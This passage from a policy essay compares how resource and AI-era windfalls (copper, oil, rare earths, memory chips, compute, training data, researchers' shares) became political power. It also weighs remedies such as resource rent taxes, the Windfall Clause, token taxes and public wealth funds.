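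That advantage could disappear if courts also awarded large damages for past training. At the settlement's $3,000 a work, five million works would cost $15 billion. A ruling that applied mainly to future training would be much better for the established companies, and they might even benefit if they stopped fighting and signed licences that new competitors couldn't afford. Large rights holders would have little reason to object if they were paid.

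### What would hold prices down

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers could use about 300 trillion tokens of public human writing. If an average book has 130,000 tokens, all the books in the Anthropic settlement make up about 0.02% of that. Good books are worth more per word than most web pages, but Alsup thought a developer needing so much text could reasonably use one book as well as another.

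Some developers might be able to train models without paying for text licences. In 2025 a group led by the nonprofit EleutherAI collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, and used it to train small models that performed about as well as Meta's models of the same size from 2023. This alternative limits what the owners of ordinary text can charge, though the result doesn't show that anyone could build a leading model the same way.

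Developers can also use synthetic data, which AI models generate. Microsoft trained its small Phi-4 model largely on such text in 2024. In *Nature* that year, Shumailov and colleagues showed that models get worse when each generation is trained only on the output of the one before. Other researchers found that keeping the original human data in the mix largely prevents this, so synthetic text works better as a supplement to human writing than as a full replacement. A new company that wants synthetic data also needs an already trained model to generate it.

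Tasks that can be checked automatically probably limit prices more. A computer can test whether a program runs or a sum is right, so a model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that this method alone had raised a model's score on a hard mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, without worked solutions from people. However, the model had already been trained on trillions of words of ordinary text. No program can reliably check whether a legal strategy or a short story is good, so experts can still charge for tasks in those fields, but higher pay soon attracts more experts.

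### Data compared with compute

Data looks like a much weaker source of power than compute. Anthropic's entire book settlement cost about half of what the company was due to pay SpaceX for one month of chips at full delivery. SpaceX can take those chips back after giving notice, but a publisher that ends a licence can't remove its books from a model already trained on them unless a court orders the model destroyed. Developers can also choose among thousands of archives, while very few companies make the most advanced chips or the memory they use.

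The exception is data that a company collects privately from its own users. A company whose coding agent has millions of customers can see which changes they accept and where the agent gets stuck. Competitors can't get these records from the web or from books, and the company collects more every day. But a company needs a good model and enough chips to serve many users before it can collect this data, so the data mostly adds to the power of companies that already have compute.

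## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A copper vein, a broadcasting licence and a researcher's shares are very different kinds of property, so the table compares how much their value changed and what their holders gained. For the four AI cases, the last two columns cover only a few years.

| Asset | Trigger | Size and speed | Holders | Supply response | Channel of conversion | How long the power lasted | What ended or limited it |
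|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, Montana | New use (electric wiring) | $30,000 mine worth millions within about ten years | A few mine owners, then one company | Fast: world output up 79% in the 1890s | Bribes, jobs, newspapers | About 1889 to 1959 | Rivals, statewide votes |
| Radio spectrum, US | New uses, changes in rights | Licences bought for $18 billion in 2012–2022 sold for $40 billion in 2025 | Networks, phone and satellite companies | Slow: officials decide | Control of broadcast news, keeping competitors out | About fifty years for the networks | Cable television, FCC rules |
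| Oil | Supply cut, change in rights | Official price up fourfold in three months | Governments; in Russia, a few businessmen | About ten years | Jobs, subsidies, arms, foreign aid | Saudi power over the market: about 12 years. Royal rule: to this day. Khodorkovsky: a few years | New oil fields; Norway's voters; Russia's police and courts |
| Rare earths | Export quotas and licences | Cerium up 36-fold in 18 months | China's government and producers | A few years after 2010, slower for heavy elements | Refusing to sell | A year or two after 2010; again since April 2025 | Substitutes, smuggling, new mines |
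| Memory chips | New use (AI servers) | One common chip up sevenfold in 2025 | Three companies | Several years per factory | Tax revenue and savings that depend on two companies | Since 2025 | Powerful customers, American export rules |
| Rented AI chips | New use | One-year H100 rent up 38% in five months | Cloud companies, SpaceX | Fast: about 2.5 times more computing power sold each year | Reserving chips or taking them back | Since about 2023 | Newer chips, cheaper models |
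| AI researchers and their shares | More compute to direct, higher expectations | Anthropic's value up nearly sixteenfold in little over a year | Founders and staff | Years of training, perhaps much less with AI | Threats to resign, campaign money, gifts | Since 2023 | Voters, limits on selling shares |
| Training data | Possible change in rights | Small so far: about $3,000 a book | Publishers, platforms | Large free supply | Hardly any so far | None so far | Fair use rulings, substitutes |

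### Patterns and exceptions

The size of a price rise does not reliably predict how much power follows. Cerium's price rose 36-fold without giving anyone lasting power, while Amalgamated got a law changed when copper was cheap.

Holders gained most when they could withhold something that others couldn't replace quickly. Amalgamated withheld wages, China withheld heavy rare earths, and OpenAI's staff threatened to withhold their work. Each time, the other side made concessions within about three months. The main exception is the Arab oil embargo, which didn't end American support for Israel. Spending on elections was less reliable for both Clark and the AI super PACs.

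When new supply is slow to arrive, the holder of an asset keeps power over buyers for longer. Power over citizens can outlast the high price if the holder has already spent the money on something durable, such as Anaconda's newspapers or the Saudi army. Khodorkovsky's oil fields were also durable, but they did not protect him, because the Russian government could run them without him. None of the private owners in these cases kept an asset that a national government was determined to take away, although EchoStar left with a large profit.

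The holder's identity also mattered when the holder was a government. Governments held the oil in both Saudi Arabia and Norway, but only in Saudi Arabia did a small group decide how to spend the money.

### Lithium, a boom that gave little power

These patterns come from cases that are interesting partly because somebody gained power or might gain it. Suppose 100 assets jump in price, a few people hold most of the supply of 60 of them, and ten of those 60 give their holders lasting power. A historian who studies only the ten will find concentrated ownership every time, even though only one in six assets with concentrated ownership led to lasting power. A fairer test would also include assets that jumped in price without much happening afterwards.

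Electric-car makers needed far more lithium for batteries, and in China the price of battery-grade lithium carbonate rose from about 50,000 yuan a tonne at the start of 2021 to nearly 600,000 in November 2022. This twelvefold rise was three times as large as the rise in oil prices in 1973–1974. The price had lost about nine tenths of that gain by the end of 2023, and in late 2024 it was below 80,000 yuan.

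The Chilean company SQM, one of the largest lithium producers, made a profit of about $3.9 billion in 2022. In 2017 it had paid about $30 million to settle American charges over payments to Chilean politicians. But SQM only leases its salt flat from the state, under a contract that gives the state a larger share as the lithium price rises, and Chile's government received more than $5 billion from the company in 2022. In 2024 SQM agreed to give the state copper company, Codelco, a majority of its lithium business on the salt flat in return for a share in mining there after 2030, when its lease was due to end.

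Above all, the holders of lithium had little time before new supply arrived. World mine output more than doubled between 2021 and 2024 as companies opened mines in Australia, China, Argentina and Africa. The holders also could not withhold supply, because mines in several countries competed for the same customers. In 2022 Argentina, Bolivia and Chile discussed an alliance modelled on OPEC, but they never formed one. The Chilean state had settled its share of the gain in 2018, before the boom. China could put pressure on buyers because it refines most of the world's lithium, but this power did not depend on the price of lithium.

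### Oil and democracy across many countries

A single boom that didn't concentrate power can't show which of the missing conditions mattered most. Researchers who compare many countries can at least include those where power didn't become concentrated. Most of them measure the outcome with the Polity index, which scores each country every year on how openly it chooses its leaders and how much their power is constrained.

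In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo objected that something else about these countries, such as their history, might explain both their dependence on oil and their lack of democracy. They therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back as far as 1800. They found no link between growing dependence on resources and authoritarian rule, and some of their calculations suggested that resources helped democracy.

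Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and found that both sides were partly right. Most of those two centuries provide little evidence about oil's effect, because as late as 1949 only four countries produced at least $100 worth of it per person (in 2007 dollars). From 1940 to 1980, autocracies with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, autocracies without oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it, and about five times as often if only countries producing at least $500 worth per person count as oil producers.

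Andersen and Ross's explanation is that governments, rather than foreign companies, now received the money. By one estimate they cite, nationalisation raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. The Saudi takeover of Aramco was part of this change. They admit they can't prove this explanation without better data on when each country took control.

They also criticise Haber and Menaldo for judging 53 resource-dependent countries one by one. Haber and Menaldo saw the pattern of a resource curse in only eight, since most had become more democratic over time. But countries without oil had democratised much faster, and only that comparison shows whether oil held the others back.

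The reanalysis is convincing evidence that something changed around 1980, but the size of the effect is uncertain. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points, still a modest drop for so much money, if it came in 1984.

### Who already holds power when the money arrives

In *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability*, Caselli and Tesei (2016) used world prices to help separate cause from effect. They identified the main export commodity, such as oil or coffee, for each of 131 countries and followed its price from 1962 to 2009. A typical country has little influence on the world price, so its politics probably didn't cause the windfall.

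The study found no effect in democracies. In autocracies, higher prices made politics less open, most of all where the regime was still fairly weak. On a scale from −10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic), a 10% price rise eventually lowers the score of a weak autocracy (−2) by 1.65 points and that of a firmer one (−6) by 0.8. The effect almost disappears in the most repressive countries. The study's model accounts for this pattern with the assumption that a ruler spends part of the windfall on staying in power, through bribes or repression, and that each additional dollar buys less security.

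Kazakhstan is one example. Its president imposed strict new requirements on political parties in 2002, after the oil price had doubled over three years. The number of legal parties fell from nineteen to eight within a year, and the country's score dropped from −4 to −6.

The published coefficients imply a fall of only about a tenth of a point in the first year, and the full 1.65-point fall seems to require the price to keep rising at 10% a year for a long time. The contrast between democracies and autocracies is more reliable than the size of the effect.

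A windfall can make a democracy more corrupt without ending it. Brazil's federal government pays its towns according to population brackets, so a town of 10,189 people is entitled to a third more than a town of 10,188 in the same state. Such towns should otherwise be much alike, so comparing them is close to an experiment. *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2012) combined this comparison with the results of random government audits. It estimated that 10% more federal money raised the share of towns with severe corruption by 7.3 percentage points, from an average of about 46%. The extra money also increased the mayor's chance of re-election by 4 percentage points and attracted less educated opponents.

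In their model, voters see roads and schools but not theft, so a mayor with a larger budget can steal more and still look competent. Jiang (2024), in *The Political Resource Curse Redux*, repeated the comparison with a smaller dataset and again found more severe corruption. The effects on opponents' education and on re-election mostly disappeared, perhaps because there were too few towns to detect them. The finding on corruption is therefore better supported than the claim that windfalls keep bad mayors in office.

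In oil-rich autocracies, some of the windfall from a rise in the oil price goes into foreign bank accounts. *Petro Rents, Political Institutions, and Hidden Wealth* (Andersen, Johannesen and colleagues, 2017) used confidential records from 1977 to 2010 of deposits in 17 places known for bank secrecy, including Switzerland and the Cayman Islands. When the oil price doubled, deposits from oil-rich autocracies rose by 22%, or almost 1.5% of those countries' GDP. The same price rise increased their GDP by about 10%, so roughly 15% of the windfall went into these accounts. The paper found no such effect in oil-rich countries with stronger checks on their rulers.

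The records show a depositor's country but not their name, so some of the money may belong to private merchants rather than government officials. But deposits from autocracies rose shortly before elections, especially in oil producers, which suggests that the owners held office and feared losing it. The true amount may be higher than the main estimate, which leaves out accounts held through shell companies in other tax havens.

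### Donors and voters in American shale towns

Oil windfalls can also change politics in an established democracy when private citizens receive them. From about 2005, American companies used fracking, which forces liquid into shale rock under high pressure, to extract oil and gas that had been too expensive to reach. The mineral rights that some landowners held suddenly became valuable.

*Voters and Donors* finds that fracking reduced voter participation and increased political donations, and that both changes favoured Republicans. The research compared people in areas with fracking wells to people in areas that never had any, before and after the boom began, according to the summary *How Fracking Increased Inequality in Political Participation*. Donors received more of the gains and less of the disruption to daily life.

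Bocconi University's *How Fracking Caused US Steer Right* reports that the Republican vote share rose by 3.2% in boom areas. One of the researchers, Fedaseyeu, gives two reasons: people who gained from shale didn't want environmental rules that might stop it, and richer people expected less from government payments and wanted lower taxes. On this account, many people changed their votes because their interests had changed, and nobody had to buy those votes.

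The boom still created at least a dozen billionaires, according to E&E News, and eight of them became top political donors who gave at least $40 million in total. Tom Corbett received $1.2 million from the oil and gas industry in his successful campaign for governor of Pennsylvania. That doesn't show that the donations won him the election, since he was also raising more than any Republican candidate there had in a decade.

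### The "intelligence curse"

Some writers expect AI to make most governments less dependent on taxing their citizens' work, as oil did for a few, and call this the "intelligence curse". They argue that states pay for schools and hospitals partly because healthy, educated workers pay more tax. If AI systems did most of the work, governments would get most of their revenue from AI companies and the businesses that used their products. Spending on citizens would then bring in little revenue, and citizens would have less to bargain with.

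*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison beyond taxes. Even a dictator needs people to serve as police officers, soldiers and officials, and they can refuse orders. AI systems could replace many of them. In this respect AI could be worse than oil, because oil production still needed workers who could strike, as they did against the Shah of Iran.

Rich countries are far from depending on AI revenue. Taxes on all company profits provided only about 12% of their tax revenue on average in 2022. Even South Korea, which increasingly depends on two memory makers, expects to get most of its tax revenue from other sources.

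AI income also comes from different customers than oil income does. Foreigners will buy Saudi oil whether or not Saudis have jobs, but many AI companies sell to businesses whose customers are workers in the same country. That gives a government a reason to protect household incomes, though the reason is weak if businesses could grow by selling mainly to each other.

### Economic routes to concentrated power

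*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats the loss of governments' incentives as one of several economic routes to concentrated power. In another, a country or company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI outgrows the rest of the world. In a third, the leader in AI claims resources in space before anyone else gets there. 80,000 Hours calls all of these routes speculative. It is especially worried about how they might combine with AI-assisted coups and with efforts to keep the public from understanding what is happening.

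Outgrowing the world would require a long lead. Suppose a company starts with 1% of the world economy, more than any company has now, and everyone else grows by 3% a year. If the company doubles every year, it reaches half of the world economy in about seven years. If it grows by 30% a year, it takes about twenty. Competitors would have that time to copy its models or build their own, and governments would have time to tax it or break it up. The argument therefore depends heavily on AI speeding up AI research so much that nobody else can catch up.

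Many specialists take the general danger seriously. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. The experts rated power centralisation among the five most severe and, on average, gave it a chance above 10% of causing a catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical precautions. But the survey counted any financial loss above $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is less than Samsung and SK hynix earned in a single quarter of 2026, so the result is better evidence of experts' concern than of the chance that a few people will end up ruling everyone else.

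### Competition and strong democracies

One reply is that AI companies will compete away the gains. 80,000 Hours accepts that continued competition could give ordinary customers improving models and make it harder for one company to dominate. The fall in token prices during 2026 supports this, although part of the gain went to the owners of scarce chips. If AI companies earned only normal profits, they would also have less money to spend on politics.

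Competition among AI companies does much more to prevent a single company from dominating than to prevent the intelligence curse. A worker who loses her job to a cheap AI system is no better off if five companies sell such systems than if one does. With competition, most of her lost wages would go to customers, through lower prices, and to the owners of whatever remained scarce, such as chips, land and electricity. A government could then come to depend on those owners instead of on AI companies.

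Another reply is that established democracies are hard to overturn. 80,000 Hours notes that they almost never have coups, and that voters, the media and people who are already powerful would resist newcomers. Norway's experience supports this, as do Caselli and Tesei's results. The shale and Brazilian studies suggest that a windfall might still change who wins elections and how much officials steal.

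The evidence from democracies has a serious gap, because it doesn't show whether votes protected these countries on their own. Norwegians could vote out a government that wasted the oil money, but most of them also had jobs, paid taxes and could go on strike. The same is true of the other democracies that Caselli and Tesei studied. If votes were enough, they might also protect a country where AI did most of the work. But if they worked because governments also needed the voters' labour, the protection could weaken as AI income grew.

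## Taxes, auctions, public funds and other remedies

A government that wants to keep a windfall from turning into power can act at several points. Auctions, taxes and public shareholdings change who gets the money. Price floors for new refineries and antitrust laws shorten the windfall by bringing in competitors. Limits on campaign spending leave the owner rich but restrict what the money can buy. Most AI proposals so far would redistribute money, and few would stop chip owners from refusing to rent out their chips.

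### Why early rules are easier to pass

The asset in the opening section pays 10 a year and would pay 50 if a new use worked out. Suppose parliament considers a tax of half of any income above 10. While buyers give the new use a 20% chance, the expected tax is 0.5 × 0.2 × 40 = 4 a year, which lowers the asset's price by 40 at a 10% discount rate. Once the new use has succeeded, the same tax costs 20 a year and lowers the price by 200. The owner then stands to lose five times as much from the tax and has much more money to spend on opposing it.

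A late tax can also put off later investors. Suppose a project costs 100 and has a one-in-five chance of paying back 600. On average it pays back 120, so investors go ahead. But if the government taxed an earlier project after it succeeded, they may expect it to take half the gain from this one too, even if it has no plans to. A success would then leave them with 350, the average would fall to 70, and they wouldn't invest.

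Rules passed before a windfall must still be in force when the money arrives. Later rules can also work if investors trust the government. Norway passed its special oil tax after the price of oil had quadrupled, and the companies stayed.

### A tax on profit above a normal return

The economists Ross Garnaut and Anthony Clunies Ross proposed a resource rent tax in 1975. A company pays it only after a project has earned back its costs plus a normal return. The company keeps an account that starts with its investment as a negative balance. Each year the negative balance grows by the normal rate of return, and the year's income reduces it. Once the balance is positive, the government takes a share of the surplus and the account starts again from zero.

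Here is the account for a mine that costs 1,000 to build and runs for five years, with a normal return of 10% and a tax rate of 50%:

| Year | Balance if the mine earns 400 a year | Tax | Balance if it earns 800 a year | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | −700 | 0 | −300 | 0 |
| 2 | −370 | 0 | 470 | 235 |
| 3 | −7 | 0 | 800 | 400 |
| 4 | 392 | 196 | 800 | 400 |
| 5 | 400 | 200 | 800 | 400 |

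When the mine's income doubles, the total tax rises from 396 to 1,435. A mine that earned only 250 a year would never pay the tax, because its return would stay below 10%. The tax therefore takes a large part of a windfall without closing barely profitable mines. But if a project fails, the company bears the whole loss, unless the state refunds part of it, as Norway does.

How much the tax raises depends heavily on how fast costs not yet deducted are allowed to grow. Australia has taxed offshore oil and gas this way since 1987 and let companies carry forward some exploration costs, increased each year by the government bond rate plus 15 percentage points. Many big gas projects paid none of the tax because their deductions grew for so long, and in 2023 the government announced that it would cap deductions at 90% of a project's income.

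The same account would work for AI chips. If a B200 earns back its price in nine months, as Ornn calculates, its owner would start paying the tax in the first year. But the tax would be easier to avoid than one on oil, because a cloud company can build its next data centre in another country, while an oil company has to drill where the oil is.

### The American oil tax of 1980

For most of the 1970s, price controls kept much American oil below the world price. When President Carter began to lift them in 1979, producers stood to gain a great deal, so he asked Congress for a tax at the same time. The timing was good because producers still wanted the government to lift the remaining controls.

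The oil tax that Congress passed in 1980 took up to 70% of the difference between the selling price and a base price that rose with inflation. With a base price of $13, a producer selling old oil at $35 owed about $15 a barrel. Congress expected to collect $393 billion by 1990 because it assumed oil prices would keep rising. But prices fell, and after they collapsed in 1986 the tax brought in almost nothing. By the time Congress repealed it in 1988, the tax had raised about $80 billion. Only about half of that was extra revenue, since companies could deduct the tax from their taxable profits.

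A windfall tax ought to collect little when there is no windfall, so the shortfall mostly shows that it is risky to plan spending around the revenue from one. The tax's effect on output is a better reason to criticize it. The Congressional Research Service estimated that the tax reduced American oil production by 1.2% to 8%. The economist Nirupama Rao later studied wells in California and found that a 10% drop in the after-tax price reduced their output by 3% to 4%. Because the tax depended mainly on the price of oil rather than on profit, it took more from wells with high production costs than a resource rent tax would have.

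### The energy levies of 2022

After Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices, European Union governments agreed on a temporary levy on oil, gas, coal and refining companies. The levy took at least 33% of a company's profit in 2022 or 2023 above 120% of its 2018–2021 average. A company that had averaged €100 million and then made €300 million owed at least 33% of €180 million, or about €59 million. Because the average included the slump of 2020, some of the profit counted as excess was only a recovery.

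Governments agreed on the levy in October 2022, when companies had already earned most of that year's profit. The levy could not have discouraged earlier investments, but ExxonMobil sued, arguing that it would discourage later ones. The EU also capped the revenue that wind farms, nuclear plants and other low-cost generators could keep at €180 per megawatt-hour. The European Commission expected the cap to raise up to €117 billion, but electricity prices soon fell and the cap raised far less.

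Britain added a 25% levy to its existing 40% tax on oil and gas profits in May 2022. It raised the levy to 35% in January 2023 and 38% in November 2024, which brought the total to 78%. Norway's combined rate has also been 78% since 1992, but British companies faced three changes in two and a half years. Harbour Energy, then the largest British North Sea producer, cut jobs and blamed the levy, although output from the fields was also declining. The levy was supposed to raise about £40 billion in six years and brought in roughly £6 billion in the first two. In November 2025 the government announced a permanent replacement that will apply only when prices are unusually high, so companies will know in advance how much tax they will owe on a windfall.

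### The Windfall Clause

A company can also promise early to share a windfall. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a binding contract under which AI companies would give away part of any enormous profit. The amount depends on the company's profit before tax as a share of world output:

| Part of profit, as a share of world output | Share the company gives away |
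|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company with profits equal to 2% of world output would give away about a tenth of those profits. In another of the proposal's examples, a company that earned $5 trillion in 2060 would owe $488 billion. If the company has a 1% chance of earning that much, promising that one payment has an expected cost of about $190 million today, at a 10% discount rate. This low expected cost is part of the legal argument that American directors may sign such a contract without breaching their duty to shareholders.

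Even so, no leading AI company has publicly signed one. The Future of Life Institute started a related project, the Windfall Trust, to design a fund that would guarantee people a basic income. In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit.

One objection is that the clause would stop good investments. If a project earns 20% before tax, the top bracket of 50% leaves 10%, and a 25% corporate tax then leaves 7.5%, probably too little to attract investors. The objection is fair for the top bracket, but no company is near it. In the 20% bracket, the same project would still return 12% after both taxes. Exempting a normal return, as a resource rent tax does, would solve most of the problem. Investors might also prefer companies that hadn't signed, which is an argument for getting all the main competitors to sign together or for making the clause a law.

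The thresholds are a bigger weakness. Four times Samsung's profit for the third quarter of 2026 is about $324 billion, or roughly 0.27% of world output. On that profit, Samsung would owe about $2 billion a year, if a clause for companies that build or use AI applied to a memory maker at all. Anthropic's founders became billionaires through the value of their shares, and a clause based on profits would have collected nothing from those gains. O'Keefe and colleagues consider market value a promising alternative, though a company might then have to pay in years when it makes no profit.

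It is also unclear who would enforce the contract against a company that earned several per cent of the world's income. Under the proposal, companies would make small payments well before the large ones, partly so that it would be harder for them to deny later that they had meant to be bound.

### What became of OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019. It limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, and any returns above investors' limits would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025 it replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares. Microsoft received 27%, worth about $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025). In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, valued the nonprofit's holding at about $130 billion and said the nonprofit would get more shares if the company reached a certain valuation.

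Suppose the old caps allowed investors and staff $1 trillion in total. The nonprofit's new stake is about 26%, not counting its right to extra shares.

| Total value for owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | With a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The shares are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is merely very successful, and they provide money much sooner. But the nonprofit would have done better under the cap if OpenAI became vastly richer than any existing company, which is when concentrated power would be most worrying. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the change took an enormous amount from the nonprofit. The title is too strong for a deal that two state attorneys general allowed, but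 the table supports his basic complaint.

The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by lawyers who had criticised the restructuring, found mixed results. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, and the chair of its safety committee testified that the committee had formally delayed two models. However, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, and the committee had no known staff of its own. The nonprofit planned to spend at least $1 billion in a year, less than 1% of its stake, which had grown to almost $200 billion.

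OpenAI adopted its cap early, when doing so required little sacrifice, and dropped it after the company's value had risen sharply. An early promise is apparently not enough if the people who must keep it can also renegotiate it. Norway's rules had rival parties to defend them, whereas OpenAI's cap depended mainly on the company's own board and the attorneys general.

### Token taxes

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) calls for research on a tax on tokens, which could make up for income tax lost to automation. At a rate of 10%, a company that charged $1 would owe the government 10 cents. Only large AI companies would pay, and only on sales to final consumers, so a business's own chatbot would be exempt. The tax would go to the country where the customer lives, so an AI company couldn't avoid it by moving its chips, and countries without AI companies would get some revenue.

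The cloud company running the model would check how many tokens the model produced. If that failed, officials would use an average for that kind of model, much as Norway uses norm prices for oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model generated its answers. Irwin and colleagues accept that nobody can yet do the first two steps reliably. They also have no complete solution for businesses that download an open model and run it on their own chips.

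Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, charged as a percentage of the bill, rather than a tax on the calculations a chip performs. They argue that if a model needed only half as many calculations for the same 1,000 tokens, revenue from a calculation tax would halve, while revenue from a token tax would stay the same. But revenue from their tax would also fall if the price per token fell, and competition would probably push companies to pass the savings on to customers.

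Countries that tax American technology companies also risk retaliation. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together, since the EU has kept its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. This might work for the EU but would be little help to a small country whose neighbours stayed out.

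*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which AI software eventually becomes abundant and earns almost none of the income, while the scarce machines it runs on earn nearly all of it. In this model, a token tax would reduce inequality at first but later have little effect. A similar pattern was already visible in 2026, when token prices fell and chip rents rose. Unlike oil revenue, a token tax would at least keep the government dependent on household spending.

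### Public wealth funds

A government could take shares instead of charging a yearly tax. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock to a public fund (Fortune 2026). His office expected the fund to hold $7 trillion and pay every American $1,000 a year, according to Tom's Hardware. The payments would cost about $340 billion a year, or 5% of the fund. Most AI companies pay small dividends or none, so the fund would probably have to sell shares every year.

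OpenAI has suggested a much smaller measure, in which AI companies would each give the government 5% of their shares. The Next Web (2026) calculated that OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. That is a one-time gift of about $125 per American. By July no other company had agreed to join. OpenAI has not said whose shares it would give. If they came from its nonprofit, a charity would be paying to win the company goodwill in Washington.

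President Trump has spoken warmly of making the public "a partner with the companies", according to The Next Web. His former AI adviser David Sacks opposed Sanders's bill (Ma, 2026).

Shares suit AI better than a profit tax in one respect, because they capture expected future profits immediately, including those of companies that currently lose money. Growiec and colleagues favour giving everyone a share of the income from capital, as long as people can't sell their shares. Russia's experience supports this condition. In 1992 the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many people sold theirs cheaply to investors who were buying them up.

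The main objection to public stakes in AI companies is that the government would profit from companies it is supposed to restrain. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that officials deciding whether to limit a model's release would have a financial interest in the outcome. OpenAI's offer became public days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects AI companies want public stakes partly as insurance against regulation.

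This worry is somewhat exaggerated for a 5% stake, because the government already has an interest in company profits through the 21% corporate tax. A delay that took a tenth off OpenAI's value would cost such a fund about $4 billion. A similar fall across the industry would cost Sanders's fund $700 billion. His bill would also give the fund voting shares, so whoever ran it could help decide what the most powerful models do.

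A state that held the windfall could itself become the concentrated power. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* warns of this danger if a sudden shock leads countries to nationalise AI, and invites designs that avoid it. The state could partly reduce this risk by holding non-voting shares, paying the income directly to citizens and letting parliament, rather than the president, appoint the managers. Norway's fund avoids much of the conflict of interest by investing only abroad. The United States could not easily copy that, because most of the leading AI companies are American.

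### The government's stake in Intel and its cut of chip sales

In August 2025 the US government bought 9.9% of the chip company Intel for $8.9 billion, at $20.47 a share, using grants it had already promised. American Companies, a business website, valued the stake at more than $50 billion in July 2026. The public made this gain because the government bought when Intel was in trouble. Congress would have had to pass a tax on the same rise after Intel's shareholders had become rich.

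The US government agreed to take no seat on Intel's board and, with some exceptions, to vote as the board recommends. It can still steer business to Intel without using its votes. In September 2025 Nvidia, which needs government licences to sell its best chips in China, announced a $5 billion investment in Intel. Nvidia's chief executive said the administration had no part in the deal, and there is no evidence that it did. But a company that needs such licences has a reason to please the government, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that influenced the investment.

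The US government's cut of Nvidia's sales to China, first 15% and then 25%, conflicts with the security grounds for restricting those sales. A payment doesn't reduce any danger the chips pose to national security, and without such a danger the restriction is hard to justify. The US Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, but in January 2026 the government put a 25% import tariff on certain advanced chips, which it could collect when chips made in Taiwan entered the United States on their way to China. The cut does move part of a windfall to taxpayers, since Nvidia can make these sales only if the government grants a licence. Auctioning a fixed number of licences would do this more openly and leave officials less room for favours.

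### Public compute and access rules

Governments can also provide computing power themselves, so that universities and small companies depend less on a few owners. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer that opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. This is very useful for academics, but it is only about a ninth of the 50,000 chips whose lease Anthropic declined to renew in November 2026. Renting those 50,000 chips at the market rate would cost a government about $2.9 billion a year, and the government would have to keep switching to newer ones.

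Most governments wouldn't pay what it would take to match the largest companies' compute. Public compute can still keep some expertise outside those companies, and regulators need that expertise to test the companies' claims. It also gives some power to the officials who allocate it. Applicants would depend less on those officials if several agencies or countries had their own machines. Longview Philanthropy wants compute spread across allied democracies for a similar reason.

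Access rules cost taxpayers less. A government could require companies to sublet chips they have reserved but barely use. Such a rule can be weak if regulators extend the deadlines, as they did for Dish's radio licences. Companies could also run pointless jobs to make their chips look busy. It may be easier to ask for a share of capacity when a company needs a building permit or a grid connection, because the government's bargaining position is strongest before the data centre is built.

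### Competition law

Competition authorities measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results. Four equal companies score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. American agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Akimitsu finds scores of about 1,150 for the use of leading AI models and 1,410 for cloud computing, but 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory, 8,100 for advanced chip packaging and 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced chips.

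American courts can punish Korean companies for breaking antitrust law, as the price-fixing case against Samsung and Hynix shows. Akimitsu therefore goes a little too far in concluding that, because the most concentrated parts of the supply chain are abroad or in the hands of states, antitrust law can't reach them. But no American court can order China to license more gallium, and a company that became a monopoly by making the best machine may not have broken any law.

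The low scores for AI models may also be too reassuring. They treat Anthropic and SpaceX as separate competitors, although one rents chips from the other. Authorities could examine such leases, along with purchases of stakes in competitors.

Competition law is also slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, won in August 2024 and got a decision on remedies in September 2025. By then the judge thought AI chatbots had changed the market, which was one reason he did not break Google up. Nvidia releases two or three generations of chips in the nearly five years that case took. Blocking a merger is usually quicker than undoing a monopoly, so competition law works best while there are still several competitors to protect.

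### Matching remedies to compute, data and talent

| Remedy | Compute | Data | Researchers and founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax above a normal return | Takes much of a jump in rents, but new data centres can move abroad | Little to collect so far | Reaches shares only if it covers unsold ones |
| Windfall Clause | Chip owners would have to sign too | Archives earn far too little to pay | Reduces the value of shares only when profits are enormous |
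| Token tax | Misses most of the chip rents | Misses licence fees | Lowers the value of their shares slightly |
| Public shareholding | Covers domestic companies only | Could include large platforms | Dilutes wealth, but may leave control alone |
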